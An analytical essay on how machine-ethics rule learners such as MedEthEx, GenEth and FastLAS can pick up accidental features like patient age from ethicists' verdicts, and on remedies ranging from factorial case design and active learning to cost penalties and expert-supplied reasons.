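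A supporter of the fair-innings argument would at least try. The commission accepts that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. A car that spared the young would shift risk onto the old, so it seems to fail this condition. But the supporter could again reply that people are young before they are old, so the risks even out over a lifetime. The better objection may be that steering a car towards an old person is worse than giving the last hospital bed to somebody else, so one can accept age as a reason in hospitals without accepting it on the road.

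### Age when a patient refuses treatment

The fair-innings argument does not support the learned rule about refusals either. It compares the claims of people who need the same scarce treatment. When a competent adult refuses an antibiotic, nobody else is waiting for it, and the question is whether the doctor should respect the patient's decision. Preferring to give a hospital bed to a 30-year-old instead of an 80-year-old is not by itself a reason to accept the 80-year-old's refusal more readily.

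Grimley Evans describes another version of the idea that does bear on refusals. People sometimes conclude that they have done all they wanted to do and that their lives are complete. He insists that only they can judge this, and that they might reach that conclusion at any age from 18 to 120. A doctor who inferred a patient's judgment from a date of birth would be taking the decision away from the patient.

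Age could still be a sign of something relevant, since an older patient might gain fewer years from a treatment or be more likely to have a condition that impairs understanding. But MedEthEx's ethicist scores benefit and autonomy directly for each patient, so if those scores are right, age gives no additional reason to decide either way.

The order in which the options are listed is irrelevant for a simpler reason. Swapping "accept" and "challenge" on a page changes nothing about the patient, the doctor or the treatment, so both versions describe the same dilemma. Giving them different verdicts would be inconsistent under any moral theory. Unlike the dispute about age, this question can be settled without a moral argument.

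### Reason, evidence or coincidence

A feature that matches the verdicts can be the reason for them, evidence of the reason, or a mere coincidence. In this constructed example, an ethicist has judged three pairs of patients who each needed the last intensive-care bed. In every pair, the younger patient was also less frail and arrived first, and the ethicist gave that patient the bed. "Give the bed to the younger patient" fits all three verdicts, but it would also fit them if the ethicist had reasoned in any of these ways:

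- **Reason:** the ethicist accepts the fair-innings argument and gives the bed to whoever has lived fewer years.
- **Evidence:** the ethicist gives the bed to the patient more likely to survive. Frailty lowers the chance of survival and is more common in old age.
- **Coincidence:** the ethicist treats whoever arrives first, and the younger patients happened to arrive first.

Distinguishing these would take two more pairs of patients, because a single pair has only two possible verdicts. The table shows who would get the bed.

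| What decides the verdict | Older patient less frail, arrives second | Older patient frailer, arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived | younger | younger |
| Chance of survival | older | younger |
| Order of arrival | younger | older |

A feature that is evidence of another is correlated with it beyond the judged cases, whereas a coincidental correlation is limited to those cases. Suppose that 60% of patients over 80 and 10% of younger patients are frail, and that the ethicist's verdicts depend only on frailty. In a set of three patients over 80 and three younger ones, age would match all six verdicts with probability 0.6³ × 0.9³, or about 16%. If half of each group were frail, the probability would be 1.6%. An age rule learned from evidence would also do fairly well on new patients, so it would be harder to detect than one learned from coincidence. But it would treat the 40% of patients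 over 80 who are not frail as if they were.

Grimley Evans objects to this error. He accepts that doctors should withhold a treatment likely to do more harm than good, and that this will exclude more old people than young ones on average. But he wants each decision to rest on the patient's own physical condition. Older patients may also benefit more from a treatment than younger ones. If the risk of dying rises with age and the treatment's side effects do not, it may prevent more deaths among older patients.

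A feature can be evidence for something that is itself only a proxy. Many considered it discriminatory to use age, and *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes how British doctors used frailty instead during the pandemic. Frailty was in turn a proxy for the chance of survival, the length of survival and quality of life. Williams similarly regards age at death as only a first approximation to how much health a person has had. So he too treats age as evidence, and he and Davies disagree partly about how good that evidence is.

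### Why matching the verdicts is not enough

Davies shows how easily people can draw the wrong principle from verdicts about age. In one survey he cites, 94% of respondents would treat a 5-year-old before a 70-year-old, and 80% would treat a 35-year-old before a 60-year-old. These answers fit either a principle that gives the young special priority or one that gives the old reduced priority. The principles disagree about people in between, since only the first favours a young adult over a middle-aged one and only the second favours a middle-aged patient over an old one.

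Davies recommends comparing patients above an age limit with patients just below it to test whether people support the limit. This comparison is a contrast case in the sense used for rule learners.

Philosophers want a moral principle to explain why acts are right as well as identify which ones are. The first reason is practical, since many rules fit the same few verdicts and a person needs some idea of why the verdicts are correct before extending them to new patients. The second is that people affected by a decision can ask for its justification. A doctor can justify accepting a patient's refusal by saying that the patient understood the treatment and nobody pressured him, but not by saying that he is 71.

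A rule could give the right verdict in every possible case without explaining any of those verdicts. One such rule is that a doctor should accept a refusal exactly when an infallible ethicist would accept it. The ethicist must have some reason for accepting the refusal, and the rule omits it.

In 2019, the philosopher Selim Berker argued that a principle that only states which acts have a moral property cannot explain why they have it, even if it covers every possible situation. If a principle instead states what makes acts right, Berker thinks that the facts it cites explain why the acts are right and that the principle adds nothing to the explanation. Gideon Rosen has developed a different view, in which general moral laws help explain particular moral facts.

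On either view, an accidental match is not an explanation. But correct learned rules also have trouble meeting this standard. A program using the rule `accept(P) :- informed(P), voluntary(P)` concludes that a refusal should be accepted when both conditions hold. A person who treats those conditions as the reasons for accepting it is adding a moral claim that the rule does not contain.

### Could there be no general rule to find?

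Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, denies that morality depends on general principles. He argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it in another. The pleasure an act gives someone is usually a reason to do it, but the pleasure a sadist takes in watching a victim suffer does not make the suffering any better.

This challenges GenEth directly, because once the program has inferred a duty to maximise a feature, more of that feature can never count against an action. A user could handle the sadist's case by splitting pleasure into innocent and cruel kinds, but would first have to recognise that the distinction mattered.

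Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that allow something to be a reason. A promise may give someone a reason to act only if nobody extracted it by force, but the absence of force is not a second reason to act. Similarly, when a patient refuses, the decision may be the reason to stop, and being informed and free of pressure may be conditions that allow it to be a reason. The learned rule would include the decision and these conditions simply as literals.

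Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularism in 2000 with an argument about learning. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that a person could pick up, so there must be some pattern.

Their argument is encouraging for learning moral rules from cases, but it supports much less than a minimal-hypothesis learner needs. A pattern could exist but have no short description. It could also depend on features missing from the vocabulary used to describe the cases, and people may recognise it without being able to write it down.

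Particularism also makes it harder to draw up a permanent list of irrelevant features. A particularist could agree that age does not matter in any of the six invented refusals and still expect it to matter in another case. The dispute over hospital beds gives even people who believe in moral principles some reason to share this caution.

### Intuitions or first principles?

MedEthEx and GenEth derive their principles from ethicists' verdicts, so a mistaken verdict can lead to a mistaken principle. Hooker and Kim object that an intuition is not an argument, and that morally irrelevant details can influence people's intuitions. They doubt that professional ethicists do any better. Their evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour.

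In a 2012 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order in which professional philosophers read moral scenarios affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. Order can therefore influence verdicts before any program looks for a rule in them, even though nobody would defend it as a reason for a verdict.

Hooker and Kim also criticise how the Andersons score autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which benefits ten thousand shareholders. To forbid this, they say, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, but with only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. This would be a serious problem for a system that added up scores, but MedEthEx and GenEth use separate bounds on each duty. The first disjunct in MedEthEx's principle protects a fully autonomous refusal however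 large the benefit of treatment. A similar disjunct could protect the manager if the ethicists had supplied a case from which the system could learn it.

Hooker and Kim's alternative is to derive tests for a machine's rules from what it means to act for a reason. They write each rule as an *action plan*, which states the conditions an agent regards as sufficient reason for an action. The plan must pass three tests:

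- **Generalisation:** the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. Stealing a watch because one can get away with it fails, since shops would improve their security if everybody did so.
- **Joint autonomy:** the plan does not interfere with other people's coherent action plans, unless they have given informed consent.
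- **Utility:** the agent can rationally believe that no available action that passes the other two tests would produce more of what the agent values as an end in itself, such as happiness.

Hooker and Kim apply these tests to the patient who refuses a drug that would make them slightly more comfortable. The Andersons judged that notifying the supervisor would violate this patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim find no support for this in Buchanan and Brock's book beyond the writers' expert opinion. The patient may not want the supervisor to know, but notification alone does not stop the patient from doing anything. If notification led to a loss of privileges, Hooker and Kim would require the patient's informed consent to that policy beforehand.

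An accidental detail could help a bad plan pass the generalisation test. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss in heavy traffic. Even if every ambulance driver did this, the circumstances are so rare that the city might never crack down, so the plan passes. But the driver would also use the siren to collect his children on time. His real plan is to use it whenever being on time is important, and that plan fails. Hooker and Kim therefore require a plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasons.

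A learner that prefers general rules also drops conditions, but it does so whenever it can fit the judged cases without them. Hooker and Kim drop a condition when the agent would act the same way without it, which cannot be determined from verdicts alone.

The three tests do not clearly exclude the age rule. Suppose a doctor sincerely plans to accept refusals from patients over 65. Every doctor could follow this plan without undermining it, and accepting a refusal does not interfere with the patient's plans. The utility test might reject the plan, because accepting a misinformed patient's refusal could cause avoidable suffering. But the same test might then require the doctor to try again with the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, as long as persuasion does not count as interference. MedEthEx's ethicists said the doctor should accept that patient's refusal.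 Anyone who agrees with them has to explain why the tests are wrong or incomplete, and would probably rely partly on their own confidence in that verdict.

Hooker and Kim say they have removed all reliance on moral intuitions and need human judgment only for matters of fact. That claim seems too strong, because somebody still has to decide what has value as an end in itself and what counts as interference, a concept they do not analyse.

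The Andersons answer doubts about intuition by saying that moral expertise exists and comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". They also rely on consensus. As Awad and colleagues describe the method, there must be consensus on the relevant features, how far each action satisfies each duty, and which action is better. Requiring this consensus would keep the order of the options out of the vocabulary, and probably age too in cases of refusal.

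It would also leave the system with no rule about age and scarce hospital beds, because the ethicists disagree. The Andersons think machines should not decide such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act anyway, and that not choosing is also a choice.

Awad and colleagues, who include both Andersons, propose asking the public about conflicts that experts cannot settle, then using ILP to extract a principle from the answers. Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, also prefers public opinion to appeals to intuition. He would offer people a series of choices to find out how much of one goal they would give up for another, then follow the person in the middle of the range.

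But public opinion about age depends on how researchers ask about it. The survey respondents whom Davies cites strongly favoured younger patients. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, participants who discussed the question together rejected the fair-innings principle from the start, calling it arbitrary and unfair. A program could therefore learn opposite rules about age from two apparently reasonable ways of consulting the public. The studies do not show that discussion changes minds, because they used different people and questions.

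Ethicists can also agree about features and verdicts but disagree about reasons. Two ethicists could both want the doctor to try again with MedEthEx's cancer patient, one because of the harm and the other because of the lost benefit. The program would record a consensus, although the two might disagree about a patient who faced only the harm or only the lost benefit.

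## What keeps accidental features out of a learned rule?

Once ethicists have agreed that age is no reason to accept a refusal, the simplest way to keep age out of the learned rule is to leave it out of the case vocabulary. FastLAS builds rules only from conditions that the user declares, so deleting the declaration of `over_65` is enough. GenEth is similarly restricted by design, because Anderson and Anderson describe each action only by how far its ethically relevant features are present or absent. Neither system could then return a rule about age or the order of the options, however well that rule fitted the verdicts. A smaller vocabulary also leaves fewer irrelevant features that could match the verdicts by chance.

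Restricting the vocabulary doesn't prevent coincidences among the duties. GenEth's driving vocabulary contained only plausible moral considerations, but after four cases the program's rule still used preventing collisions where preventing harm would have fitted equally well. Proxies for a removed feature can also remain. If someone removes `over_65` but keeps `retired`, and the three accepted patients are the only retired ones, the learner returns a rule about retirement.

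Age can affect the advice even when no feature mentions it. MedEthEx never receives a patient's age, but a person decides whether each refusal is fully autonomous. Someone who thinks older patients are more thoughtful might give them higher autonomy scores for the same behaviour. A reader of the principle would see only a bound on autonomy, not the influence of age on the scores.

Možina and colleagues give the opposite advice. None of the learners they compared had much trouble with the 52 irrelevant attributes in their welfare-benefit cases, so they recommend including as much information as possible. They worry that leaving out a crucial attribute would do more damage. That is reasonable with 2,400 cases, since an irrelevant yes/no feature has almost no chance of matching so many verdicts. With only six cases, at least one of 52 such features would probably match every verdict by chance.

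### Varying the features independently

Instead of removing age, the ethicists can choose cases in which it varies independently of everything else. The most thorough method, which statisticians call a full factorial design, uses every combination of the features. Three yes/no features give eight combinations:

| Informed | Voluntary | Over 65 | Ethicists' verdict | Age rule | Number among the original six patients |
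|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | accept | accept | 3 |
| yes | yes | no | accept | challenge | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | challenge | accept | 0 |
| yes | no | no | challenge | challenge | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | challenge | accept | 0 |
| no | yes | no | challenge | challenge | 1 |
| no | no | yes | challenge | accept | 0 |
| no | no | no | challenge | challenge | 1 |

The six original patients covered only four of the eight combinations, because three of them had the same one. The age rule is wrong in exactly the four missing combinations. If the examples cover all eight, any rule that fits them must agree with the ethicists' standard on every patient the vocabulary can describe.

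Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of cases, so four features need 16 cases and ten need 1,024. Ethicists could not judge 1,024 dilemmas with much care.

Using only half the combinations can still let age into the learned rule. Suppose the ethicists judge only the first, fourth, sixth and seventh rows. These rows include all four combinations of any two features, and the seventh rules out the age rule. But the ethicists accept only the first patient's refusal, so "informed and over 65" and "voluntary and over 65" fit the four verdicts as well as the intended rule does.

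There is a much easier option if the ethicists already know which features they regard as irrelevant. They can take a patient whose refusal they accepted and describe a second patient with the same relevant features but every irrelevant feature reversed. If they accept the second patient's refusal too, a rule with a single set of conditions cannot cover both patients if it mentions any reversed feature, because whatever it requires of that feature will be true of only one of them. One extra case therefore removes every such rule, even if there are fifty irrelevant features.

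This shortcut doesn't work for principles with alternative sets of conditions. The rule "Accept if the patient is over 65, or is informed and acts voluntarily" covers both patients. We need another case to rule it out, such as a misinformed patient over 65.

The verdict on the reversed case is new evidence if an ethicist judges the case afresh, but if a program copies the old verdict, the designer has assumed that the reversed features are irrelevant. Adding a copy of each case with the actions swapped, as MedEthEx does, relies on an assumption of this kind, though few people would object to it.

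Features can also be assigned at random when there are too many combinations to include them all. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, used randomly generated scenarios so that researchers could estimate the separate influence of characteristics such as age. Its design is useful here, but its answers record only what members of the public preferred and do not establish which choices were right.

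Choosing each patient's age at random stops a writer's habits from linking age to the verdict. Age can still match the verdict by chance, but adding cases soon removes such matches.

The welfare-benefit experiments provide some evidence that designing cases in this way helps. The neural networks learned the condition about age and sex far better from cases in which each ineligible person failed exactly one condition. But constructing those cases required knowing all six conditions, and ethicists who have never written down their standard would find such cases harder to construct.

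### Asking about the cases where rules disagree

A learner can also help choose the cases. It lists the rules that still fit and looks for a new case on which they disagree. An ethicist then judges that case. Machine learning researchers call this *active learning*.

Suppose the vocabulary for the six patients also records whether "accept" was the first option on the page, which it was only for the three accepted patients. Two rules with two literals fit all six verdicts. One requires the patient to be over 65, and the other requires "accept" to come first. Six rules with three literals also fit, because any two of the conditions `informed`, `voluntary`, `over_65` and `accept_listed_first` are enough. Only one of these eight rules is the ethicists' own.

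The list has to include rules longer than the shortest. If it contained only the two shortest, the ethicists could use one more verdict to eliminate the rule about option order, but they would be left with the rule about age.

The choice of the next patient makes a large difference:

| Next patient | Rules that accept | Rules that challenge | Ethicists' verdict | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
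| Informed, voluntary, under 65, "accept" second | 1 | 7 | accept | 1 |
| Informed, voluntary, over 65, "accept" second | 4 | 4 | accept | 4 |
| Misinformed, voluntary, over 65, "accept" first | 5 | 3 | challenge | 3 |

The verdict on the first patient leaves only the intended rule, because every other rule on the list depends on age or option order. This is the same method as reversing all the irrelevant features at once. But a program that assigns the eight rules equal probability would choose the second patient, since either verdict would eliminate half of them. It would need three well-chosen verdicts to get from eight rules to one, while an ethicist who already suspects that age and option order are the accidental features can do it with one.

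Neither method rules out hypotheses too long to be on the list. The principle that accepts anyone who is over 65, or who is informed and acts voluntarily, has five literals and fits all seven verdicts after the first patient.

FastLAS can check whether a verdict on a proposed case would add information. As D'Asaro explains, the user describes the case and a possible conclusion, and FastLAS returns two hypotheses that fit the existing examples: the best-scoring one that gives this conclusion and the best-scoring one that does not. If either does not exist, the examples already determine the answer within the given vocabulary, and a verdict would add nothing. If both exist, a verdict would eliminate at least one.

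The shortest rule that accepts the refusal of the informed patient under 65 is the intended one, which has three literals, while the shortest rule that does not accept it has two. FastLAS would therefore challenge this refusal, but the margin would be only one literal, so the ethicists would know not to rely on that answer. FastLAS allows one such query per task, and a person still has to think of the case.

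According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth's help system suggests what type of case might further refine the principle. Their article does not explain how the system chooses its suggestions or report whether they improved any of the published principles. In the driving example, a useful suggestion would have been a case where staying in lane conflicts with protecting a pedestrian.

The best-known use of this approach in inductive logic programming (ILP) is the Robot Scientist, a biology system described by Cropper and Dumančić. It uses ILP to generate hypotheses, designs and runs its own experiments to test them, interprets the results and repeats the cycle. In research on yeast genes, it became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently.

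Whether yeast grows doesn't depend on what the researchers believe, but in machine ethics the answers come from the ethicists, so this method can only bring the rule closer to their judgments. If they favour older patients without realising it, the method will recover that preference. The ethicists may also disagree on the most informative cases, and GenEth's developers would then leave those cases out.

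### Changing the cost function

The remaining remedies can work without any new cases. One is to change how the learner compares the rules that already fit. FastLAS returns the hypothesis *H* with the lowest total score:

S(H) = sum of the costs of the rules in H + sum of the penalties for examples that H leaves uncovered

The user writes the conditions under which a rule incurs a cost. The usual setting charges one point per literal, but the user can add an extra charge for a particular feature. In D'Asaro's access-control example, one extra point for conditions about a person's role was enough to change the learned policy. A similar charge for `over_65` would have this effect on the six patients, leaving option order aside:

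| Extra charge for using age | Over 65 | Informed and over 65 | Informed and voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2** | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | **3** | 4 | **3** |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | **3** |

The lowest score in each row is in bold. The extra penalty must exceed the number of literals the accidental rule saves. A penalty of 1 only equals that number, so the rules tie. An ethicist who doesn't know how long the intended rule is would have to choose a large penalty.

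Penalizing the use of age is more flexible than removing age from the vocabulary, because the learner can still use age if no lower-scoring rule fits. Suppose the vocabulary lacks `voluntary` and the penalty is 10. FastLAS would return the age rule with a score of 12. FastLAS can print the score, and a user who looked at it would see that something was wrong. If age were also missing from the vocabulary, FastLAS would report that the task had no solution. Both results are useful, but a user who reads only the rule could miss the high score.

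Setting the penalty is a moral judgment, just as removing the feature is, because nothing in the six verdicts shows that age deserves a penalty of 10 and being informed deserves none. The user also has to suspect the right features. If `accept_listed_first` is in the vocabulary without a penalty, the learner will return the two-literal rule about option order instead. Penalizing every feature outside an approved list of duties would avoid this, but would also discourage the learner from using a relevant feature that the ethicists had overlooked.

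Law, Russo and colleagues (2020) introduced custom scoring in *FastLAS* because a preference for short rules often produces very general ones, which may be dangerous when there are few examples. In access control, a general rule may admit people who should be kept out. The paper suggests that a security system should prefer to avoid this error, while in healthcare wrongly denying access may be more dangerous.

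One study compared several cost functions on logs of requests to use project files and other resources. Replacing the count of literals with a score that encourages more general policies raised the share of legitimate requests granted from 90.5% to 99.1%, but lowered the share of granted requests that were legitimate from 95.1% to 91.7%. The choice of score therefore controlled the balance between wrongly denying requests and wrongly granting them, but it is less clear whether it led to better reasons for granting access.

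Law and colleagues also designed a score that penalises a rule for the number of people it would admit. This score did better on a measure that counts every admission of someone who had never requested access against a policy. On four resources, results rose from 0.02–0.04 to 0.05–0.11, out of a maximum of 1. Law and colleagues do not claim that the measure is good.

A preference for narrow rules would also miss the intended rule about refusals. Of the eight possible combinations of features, the age rule accepts four and the intended rule accepts two. "Informed, voluntary and over 65" accepts only one and still fits the original six verdicts, so a learner preferring the narrowest rule would choose it. The doctor would then still challenge every refusal by a younger patient.

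In 2026, D'Asaro repeated the length-based experiment on the project logs and obtained almost the same accuracy. FastLAS returned about 55 rules, some of which granted access to a single named user. When he let the learner ignore an example for a one-point penalty, the number of rules fell to about nine, because ignoring an odd request carried a smaller penalty than adding a rule for it. The share of legitimate requests granted rose from 90.5% to 100%.

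The logs contain few denials, so this improvement is less clear than it looks. The first set of training data had 409 granted requests and 40 denied ones. If the unseen requests had the same mix, the longer policy would wrongly grant about 18 of every 40 requests that it should deny, and the shorter one about 22. One of the nine rules lets anybody read anything. Allowing exceptions removed the rules about individual users, but it also let the learner ignore some of the denials that might have kept its general rules from being too broad.

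Another approach, used by Možina (2009) in *Argument Based Machine Learning*, is to lower a rule's estimated quality according to how many candidate rules the learner tested, which corrects for multiple comparisons. This made the rule learner CN2 significantly more accurate. The correction guards against chance matches, but it would not remove a correlation that comes from a writer's habits, because that correlation is real within the data.

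### Asking experts for their reasons

All of these methods still give the learner nothing but features and verdicts. *Argument-based machine learning* adds an expert's reason for some of the verdicts. Možina and colleagues introduce it with three applications for credit:

| Customer | Hair colour | Financial position | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Brown | blond | rich, but does not pay regularly | approved |
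| Miss White | blond | not rich, but pays regularly | approved |
| Mr Grey | grey | neither rich nor a regular payer | refused |

The rule "Approve credit if the customer is blond" fits all three decisions with a single condition. Suppose the expert explains that Mrs Brown received credit because she is rich. The learner must then find a rule that is true of her and includes being rich among its conditions, so the rule about blond hair no longer counts as an explanation of her approval.

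Their program, an extended version of CN2, starts its search from the expert's reason and adds further conditions only if they improve the rule. The reason does not have to hold in every case. An expert can say that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich without claiming that every rich customer should get it, and the program can add conditions to exclude those who should not.

In this example, the definition still allows a rule that requires a customer to be both rich and blond, because that rule includes the expert's reason. A preference for short rules would remove the unnecessary condition. The requirement also covers only the cases that the expert has explained, so the learner could still use blond hair to explain Miss White's approval until somebody adds that she pays regularly.

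For the six patients, one full explanation would be enough to keep age out of the rule. If an ethicist says that the doctor should accept the 71-year-old's refusal because she is informed and under no pressure, the shortest permitted rule is the intended one. If the ethicist mentions only that she is informed, the learner can complete the rule with either `voluntary` or `over_65`, which are equally short. Such an omission could easily happen, because people often leave out reasons that seem obvious.

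An ethicist's reasons could also have settled the question that MedEthEx's verdicts left open. The cancer patient faced both harm and a lost benefit. If the ethicist had said that the doctor should try again because of the harm alone, that would have supported the published principle. Citing both would have supported a narrower principle.

### What the experiments with reasons found

The expert's explanations in the welfare-benefit experiment removed the false upper age limit, but none of them mentioned age, which makes the result less reassuring. The false rule disappeared after the expert explained a different case, in which a hospital was too far away for an in-patient's spouse to qualify. The new distance rule probably covered the cases that the age rule had accounted for.

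An explanation can also introduce an error. A person loses the benefit after missing any two of the five yearly contributions. In the first case the expert explained, the applicant had missed three, and the expert listed all three as the reason. The learner then produced a rule that requires exactly those three contributions to be missing, and this rule stayed in the final set. The final rules got only one test case wrong, that of a man who had missed two contributions, a pair that none of the rules covered.

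A more serious weakness is that the method asks the expert only about cases the program gets wrong. Možina and colleagues repeatedly trained the program on 70% of the training cases and tested it on the other 30%. They asked the expert about whichever case it misclassified most often, and stopped when there were no more errors. A perfect coincidence causes no errors, so the expert would never have to explain a case that the false rule about men's pension age got right. That rule was still there after all seven explanations. For small sets of dilemmas, it would be safer to ask for reasons in every case.

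The measured benefits of the explanations were larger when some of the training labels were wrong. Možina and colleagues replaced 20% of the labels with random ones, and average accuracy was 92.0% with the explanations and 88.7% without them. The explanations remained correct in this test.

*Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to a harder concept, the "bad" bishop. Chess players call a bishop bad when its own side's pawns restrict it, but even experts find the idea hard to define. Two strong players on the research team classified the bishops in 200 positions. The program learned from half the positions and was tested on the other half.

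This version adds a step for cases that the expert's reason does not fully explain. The program looks for a second case that seems to fit the same reason but has the opposite label, and the expert explains the difference. In the first example, the experts said that pawns did not seriously restrict a bishop's movement, so it was not bad. The program then found another bishop that could also move freely but that they had called bad. They replied that more pawns stood on squares of the second bishop's colour, some of them in the centre, and the program added this to the rule.

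Accuracy rose from 72% to 95% after seven explanations, but the researchers also added five new features to the vocabulary during the process, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the explanations alone. A learner with those features from the start might have done nearly as well. Asking experts for explanations can still reveal that a vocabulary is incomplete, since their answers mentioned things that the program could not yet describe. In one case their reason was so complicated that nobody could turn it into a feature.

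Možina reports that the argument-based version of CN2 did better than the original in every experiment, but that there were too few experiments for a valid statistical test. He also found that giving the program random reasons did not lower its accuracy, and concludes from this that the method cannot do worse than ordinary CN2.

That conclusion goes too far for moral rules. Unlike random reasons, an ethicist's mistaken reasons may all err in the same direction. If an ethicist says that the doctor should accept a refusal because the patient has lived a full life, that reason allows the learner to use the age rule. The rule would still score well on cases the same ethicist wrote, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the harm.

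### How much work each remedy requires

The remedies differ in what an expert has to know beforehand. A full design covers every combination of *k* yes/no features, so the expert doesn't have to judge which features are relevant but does have to give 2^*k* verdicts. Removing or penalising features takes a few minutes if someone already knows which ones to suspect.

| Remedy | Coincidences it removes | Coincidences it can leave | Work for the expert |
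|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the vocabulary | any that use an excluded feature | those among duties, proxies or biased scores | one decision per feature |
| Use every combination of features | all those among the chosen features | those with features nobody included | 2^k verdicts |
| Reverse every irrelevant feature in an accepted case | those in a rule with one set of conditions | those in rules with alternatives | one verdict, after deciding what is irrelevant |
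| Ask where rules disagree | those in listed rules that conflict with the new verdicts | those in longer rules | often a few verdicts |
| Charge extra for suspect features | those that no longer give the cheapest rule | those with features nobody suspects | one charge per feature |
| Ask for reasons | those that replace a stated reason | those in unexplained cases or added conditions | one explanation per chosen case |

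Experts may find it easier to rule out accidental features after seeing a learned rule. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, observes that experts cannot supply all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some results first. An ethicist who has never considered the patients' ages has no reason to remove age, penalise it or vary it. But after reading a rule that accepts refusals only from patients over 65, the ethicist could quickly write a case in which an informed 30-year-old refuses treatment.
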